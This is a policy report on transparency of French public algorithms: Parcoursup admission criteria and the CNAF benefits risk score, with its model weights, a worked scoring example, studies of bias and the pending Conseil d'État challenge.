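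Both sides claimed victory. UNEF's press release *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of opacity and a right of access to the algorithms, while the ministry welcomed the decision as confirming its system. UNEF had won the publication of criteria, but the ministry's reading on algorithms was closer to the text of the decision. The ministry later said, in a reply to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale, that panels may withhold some of the documents they use, including algorithms.

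### What people can obtain today

- **A rejected candidate** has one month from the refusal to ask for the criteria and methods the panel applied and the educational reasons for its decision. The answer can include the weights and the criteria in the panel's algorithm. The candidate cannot insist on the source code.
- **A student union** can request the general criteria for any course and read the report that the course must publish after each round. It cannot require a university to hand over a panel's spreadsheet, the coefficients in it or any other local code.
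- **A researcher** has the same rights as the union. Neither is a candidate, and the exemption makes no allowance for research.

Anyone can also read the published national code. AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019) reports that in January 2019 the oversight committee considered the ministry's spreadsheet subject to disclosure in the version offered to institutions. A researcher could use a blank copy to study how the tool combines marks, but would still not know the weights used to choose between Alice and Bruno.

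### How many courses use local tools and publish their criteria

The latest count of local tools dates from 2019, when half of all courses used the ministry's spreadsheet, according to oversight committee figures quoted by the Conseil constitutionnel. That count excludes panels with their own spreadsheets. Courbon and Gumbs wrote in February 2026 that panels use automated tools "most often", but gave no number.

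The Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master found that 73% of courses in the 2025 round had supplied a report on the previous round. Another 3% were new, and 12% were apprenticeships that admit anyone who finds an employer. The remaining 12% had no report and no explanation. Excluding the new courses and the apprenticeships, about one in seven failed in their duty to publish, five years after the court's decision. The committee wants those courses to be penalised.

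A published report may still contain little about refusals. Candidates can see the grades and school subjects of people offered places in earlier years. But the committee says that selective courses do not disclose the simple criteria they use to reject people, although the ministry has asked them to. The committee had called for verifiable refusal criteria in its *7e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2025).

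Course pages now show a percentage for each broad criterion, such as 60% for academic results and 2% for outside interests. These figures are more precise than the general criteria the court had in mind, but outsiders cannot check them against the calculation. Courbon and Gumbs describe a pupil whom a selective course rejected at the first stage. The course page listed motivation as "essential", with a weight of 15%, yet the reasons the pupil received seemed to consist only of weighted grades. One case cannot show how common this is, but in 2020 the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, also found that the published expectations did not always match the settings the panels finally chose.

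Panels receive so many applications that it is tempting to rely on grades. In 2018 a Bordeaux lycée received 2,935 applications for 96 places in its science preparatory classes. Courbon and Gumbs calculate that one person would need 489 hours to read them all at ten minutes each. They fear that some panels make their first cut on grades alone. If so, some candidates are eliminated before the human assessment that helped to justify the exemption.

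### Should the weights be secret?

Supporters of the exemption argue that a panel cannot separate its criteria from its judgement of the candidates. Teachers may adjust a weight after seeing how it affects particular files, and they may speak less freely if they expect to defend every setting in public. The oversight committee also objected to the phrase "local algorithms" in its early reports, arguing that panels merely use spreadsheets to decide the order in which they examine files, as juries have long done. If so, the formula would reveal little about the final ranking and could mislead people who mistook it for the decision.

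But publishing the formula should do little harm if it matters so little. UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, told AEF info (*QPC Parcoursup*, 2020) that defining an algorithm is not part of deliberating, so disclosing the algorithm reveals no deliberations. The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion in January 2019 and added that candidates need the weights before they choose their courses. A report after the admissions round comes too late for that. The Cour des comptes recommended repealing the exemption. It doubted that the panels were juries, since the head of the institution takes the decision.

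There is a convincing case for keeping secret the marks a panel gives after reading a file and the corrections it makes by hand, because they reveal what the panel thought of a candidate. The case is much weaker for the coefficients the panel applies to everyone's grades. The ministry's spreadsheet keeps the coefficients and the marks in different columns, so a university could publish the coefficients without the marks. Courbon and Gumbs similarly propose that courses publish the algorithms they use for the initial ranking and explain how they take account of everything other than school reports.

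## The family benefits risk score: what access to source code lets an auditor check

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) is the national fund that pays family, housing and several other benefits to 13.8 million households through its local offices, the CAFs. Since 2010 it has given recipients a score between 0 and 1, according to Amnesty International (2024). A higher score means that a household more closely resembles ones that a CAF has overpaid, and the score can lead to a visit from an inspector. The sociologists Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018) describe data mining, the technique behind the score, as the central tool of the policy for checking recipients.

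CNAF estimated the risk score's rules from the results of earlier checks, whereas the tax calculator applies rules from a statute. An auditor of the score therefore has to ask how well it predicts overpayments and which households it exposes to inspection.

### Old versions released, the live one withheld

In 2022 the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the variables in the model, their thresholds and coefficients, the statistical uncertainty of each coefficient, and past models (La Quadrature du Net, 2022). CNAF sent its comments to CADA on 7 December, and CADA gave its opinion (no. 20226179) on 15 December. CADA applied the offence-detection exception to the version in use, so CNAF could keep that version secret. In March 2023 CNAF released parts of the source code of older versions, according to the list of exhibits in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*,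 a court filing of 30 January 2026.

The association published its analysis on 27 November 2023. According to *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF*, a written question to the government from the deputy Lepvraud, the association describes a program that gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the coefficients up and converts the total into the score. The association concluded that the scoring discriminated against the people in the most precarious situations. A week later, *Le Monde* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published their own investigation.

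The variables and weights that the association later filed in court came from the 2010 and 2014 versions. CNAF had introduced the 2018 model in the CAFs at the end of 2019, so the released code was already out of date. Auditors could use it to show that the retired versions had raised the scores of poorer households, but not whether the model then in use still did.

### Could claimants use the code to avoid checks?

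Defenders of secrecy argue that people who knew the weights could lower their scores. Critics reply that most of the variables are circumstances nobody can easily change. An undated CNAF table, *Modèle DMDE 2018*, lets readers test both claims on the model that CNAF kept secret. The model has about 40 variables, and the critics are right about most of them. A claimant can do little about having three teenagers, holding a non-EU nationality or living in an area with many low-income households.

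But a few variables were easy to manipulate. If a household had submitted its bank details between one and five months earlier, the model halved its estimate of the household's odds of a large overpayment. A claimant who knew this could have resubmitted them every few months. CNAF's argument therefore had some force for the 2018 model.

The argument that disclosure would help claimants manipulate their scores has much less force for the successor, the 2026 model. CNAF excluded data on behaviour, such as log-ins, phone calls and the exchange of documents, as well as data on earlier checks and disputes. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), CNAF's technical note on the model, gives ethical reasons for these exclusions. They also removed most of what a claimant could have manipulated.

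The one remaining exception involves corrections to income declarations. The state now fills in people's quarterly declarations, and the model raises the risk score of households that have repeatedly corrected the figures downwards by more than €150 a month on average. A dishonest claimant can read that threshold in the code and stay below it, though this limits how much they can hide. Someone who conceals self-employment altogether doesn't need the code, because the model can only count self-employment that the CAF knows about, and so raises the score of people who declare it.

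The score's role in detecting offences is also debatable. CNAF says in its technical note that nearly all its checks look for errors, not fraud. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, of which about 11,600 (7%) found fraud. But these were 26% of all cases of fraud that the CAFs detected, so the exception is plausible.

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of the 2026 model, including the weights. According to the plaintiffs in the case against the score, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the code in court five days later and did not mention the publication. The 2018 model had by then been superseded. La Quadrature du Net requested it on 28 January under the access law, which treats each version as a finished document. CNAF had not replied when the association filed its observations two days later.

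The table of the 2018 model gives the model's weights but does not include its code. It also lists 788% of the sampled households with a recent birth grant as having a large overpayment, which is impossible. The intended figure is probably 7.88%, but only the sample data could confirm that.

### How the 2026 model calculates a score

CNAF built the model from 12,000 households that it had picked at random and checked. The CAF had overpaid 18% of these households by a total of at least €600 each over at least six months. CNAF calls such an overpayment the target, and the model estimates the probability that a household has received one.

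It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the household is in a given category and 0 if it isn't, and each b is the coefficient for that category. The constant b₀ sets the score of a reference household, for which every x is 0. Coefficients are hard to interpret, so CNAF's note lists odds ratios instead. The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, and a coefficient b multiplies them by e^b, which is the odds ratio. For example, a coefficient of 0.74 gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, so the odds slightly more than double.

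CNAF uses two sub-models because pre-filled declarations have changed the errors people make. It applies one with 17 variables to the months before the reform, which reached most of the country in March 2025, and one with 11 variables to the months after it. The final score averages the two, weighted by how many of the last 24 months came before and after the reform. The pre-reform sub-model will drop out of the score in March 2027.

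Suppose a woman lives with her 20-year-old son, who is a student. She earns 80% of the minimum wage and receives €250 a month in housing benefit and €200 in *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low-paid workers. She belongs to the reference category for every variable not listed here:

| Her situation | Odds ratio before the reform | Odds ratio after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
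| A child who is a student | 1.5 | not used |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité* of €150 to €250 a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Income of 0.6 to 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Has answered the question about maintenance payments | 1.9 | not used |
| **All of these multiplied together** | **13.4** | **7.6** |

Her odds are therefore 13.4 times those of the reference household in one sub-model and 7.6 times in the other. CNAF's table omits the constant, so a reader cannot convert these ratios into a score from the table alone. If, for illustration, the reference household had a 5% risk in both sub-models (odds of 1 to 19), her scores would be 0.414 and 0.285. At the start of September 2026, six of the previous 24 months fell before the reform, so her final score would be 0.25 × 0.414 + 0.75 × 0.285, or about 0.32.

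If she had also corrected her pre-filled income downwards as described above, and specialist staff had not verified the corrections, the newer sub-model would multiply her odds by 2.9, raising her score in that sub-model from 0.285 to 0.536. CNAF's note wrongly describes this as multiplying the risk score by 2.9, although the score in this example less than doubles. The table for the 2018 model also wrongly treats odds ratios as if they multiplied probabilities.

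In the weights, answering the maintenance question has an odds ratio of 1.9, whether the household says that it receives maintenance or that it doesn't. Only households that have never answered the question avoid the increase. The variable seems mainly to identify people who have to file quarterly declarations.

### What an auditor cannot learn from the code

The published programs let outsiders repeat this exercise for any household and change one circumstance at a time. They also contain details missing from CNAF's explanation. For instance, La Quadrature du Net found in the code that the variable on children's activities concerns only children over 16.

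In its press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), CNAF promises to release the variables, their weights and the way the program combines them. An auditor would need other documents to check whether the weights are accurate. About 1% of the sample, or 120 households, had recently started or stopped self-employed work, and the older sub-model gives them an odds ratio of 1.8. An estimate from so few households may be quite imprecise. CNAF's table includes no measure of uncertainty, although the association had asked for one in 2022. To recalculate the weights, an auditor would need the 12,000 files, which contain details of people's incomes and families.

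The choice of target is also outside the formula. CNAF looks only for overpayments because, by its estimate, 60% of them are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. But a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to claimants, and a model that isn't built to find these people can still run exactly as intended.

The code also doesn't contain error rates. Among randomly chosen households, 18% are in the target group, so checks based on the score must find a clearly higher share to justify the effort. CNAF's note describes plans to compare the score with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, but it gives no results.

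The score is only one factor in who receives a visit. Inspectors work from a list with the highest scores at the top, but they also consider other information and plan their routes. The plaintiffs quote the minutes of a 4 November 2025 meeting of CNAF's ethics working group as saying that inspectors check almost all of the top 1%. According to the same minutes, published by CNAF (2025), 37% of files with a score of at least 0.9 under the 2018 model went unchecked for twelve months.

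### The 2025 study of the highest scores

The woman in the example is a lone parent, but the 2026 model has no variable for lone parents and puts her in the same category as other single people. Even so, an October 2025 study by CNAF's statistics department found that lone-parent households, especially those headed by women, were overrepresented in the top 5% of scores.

The study compared these households with all recipients in 2024, for both the 2018 and the 2026 models. The plaintiffs' filing lists other overrepresented groups, including households with children, people out of work and households with a non-EU national. CNAF had removed nationality from the 2026 model, but the overrepresentation persisted, probably because the remaining variables, such as income and benefits received, are linked to nationality. Someone reading the code could suspect this but not measure it without data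 on the whole population.

Overrepresentation alone does not prove that the model treats a group unfairly. In the sample behind the 2018 model, 18.7% of lone-parent families had a large overpayment, compared with 6.6% of couples with children, so even an accurate score would put more lone parents near the top. A more informative test would compare how often each group received a high score among households that the CAF had paid correctly. CNAF could run this test with its random checks.

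The plaintiffs report that CNAF told the court its own study is not reliable or significant. They reply that the study covers every recipient, not a sample, and that the top 5% should include nearly everyone the CAFs check because of the score. In 2021, the CAFs checked about 1.9% of households for this reason. The plaintiffs are probably right that the differences persist among those households, but only data on actual checks can settle the point.

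The study did not come with the published code. CNAF gave it to its ethics committee, which includes some of the plaintiffs. They argue that the study is an administrative document that anyone may request.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked CNAF to stop using the score. CNAF did not answer, which counted as a refusal on 16 September 2024. In October, the organisations filed La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance* with the Conseil d'État (case no. 498440). They are challenging the scoring system itself, so they do not have to show that it affected any particular repayment demand.

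In a later filing, the plaintiffs argue mainly that the scoring is disproportionate, breaches the EU's restrictions on automated decisions, and discriminates indirectly. If these arguments fail, they argue that it discriminates directly or has no legal basis. The filing is on the website of ANAS, an association of social workers and one of the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs cite the SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. They say that CNAF likewise makes its decision when it calculates the score, before any inspector opens the file. They report that CNAF denies that calculating a score is a decision and says that inspectors do not see the scores directly. The plaintiffs answer that inspectors see the files in order of score, which has much the same effect.

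The minutes of November 2025 contain evidence for both sides. If inspectors check nearly all of the top 1%, the score largely decides whether those households are checked. But if more than a third of very high scores lead to no check within a year, inspectors evidently use some judgement about households outside the top 1%. According to an internal note released through the access-request site Ma Dada, CNAF set inspectors individual targets in 2014 for on-site checks based on the score. This suggests that inspectors were not entirely free to ignore the score.

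A ruling for the plaintiffs on this point could also limit secrecy, because decision 2018-765 DC bars agencies from making fully automated decisions with algorithms they have to keep secret.

The plaintiffs argue that CNAF discriminates directly whenever it uses a protected characteristic, such as family situation or economic vulnerability, to raise a score. By their account, CNAF replies that it needs this information anyway to calculate benefits. They object that using the information to select people for checks puts those people at a disadvantage, while using it to calculate their benefits does not.

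The distinction is fair, but the plaintiffs' rule would make it hard to use almost any risk-based selection for means-tested benefits, since the errors depend on income and family circumstances. CNAF says in its technical note that economic criteria are unavoidable and that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income. However, CNAF has yet to publish the comparisons with simpler methods that it needs to show that the score is necessary.

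The Défenseur des droits submitted observations in October 2025. The plaintiffs cite them to support their view that no legitimate aim justifies the overrepresentation of protected groups.

In a joint statement, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (Syndicat des avocats de France, 2026), the plaintiffs and their allies call on the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026. Neither side appears to have announced a ruling by early December.

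### When the weights are not in the code

CNAF wrote its coefficients, or weights, into the programs, so anyone who obtains the programs also obtains the weights. The source code of a neural network usually describes only the network's structure, while the weights, which may number in the billions, are stored in a separate file. An auditor could learn almost nothing from the code alone about how such a system treats lone parents.

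French law defines administrative documents broadly, so a file of weights that an agency produced or received should qualify, subject to the usual exceptions. But the statute lists source code as an example and does not mention weights, so an agency could dispute this. A supplier could also invoke business secrecy. Training data would be harder to obtain because it often contains personal information.

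Nobody could read a large neural network's weights the way one can read CNAF's table. An auditor would have to run the network on many test cases, and would need the training data to investigate where a bias came from.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act instead gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems significantly affect them. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since been revising its timetable for high-risk systems. The article also may not help CNAF's claimants, because CNAF writes about AI as something it may use in future, which suggests that it does not regard its logistic regression as AI.
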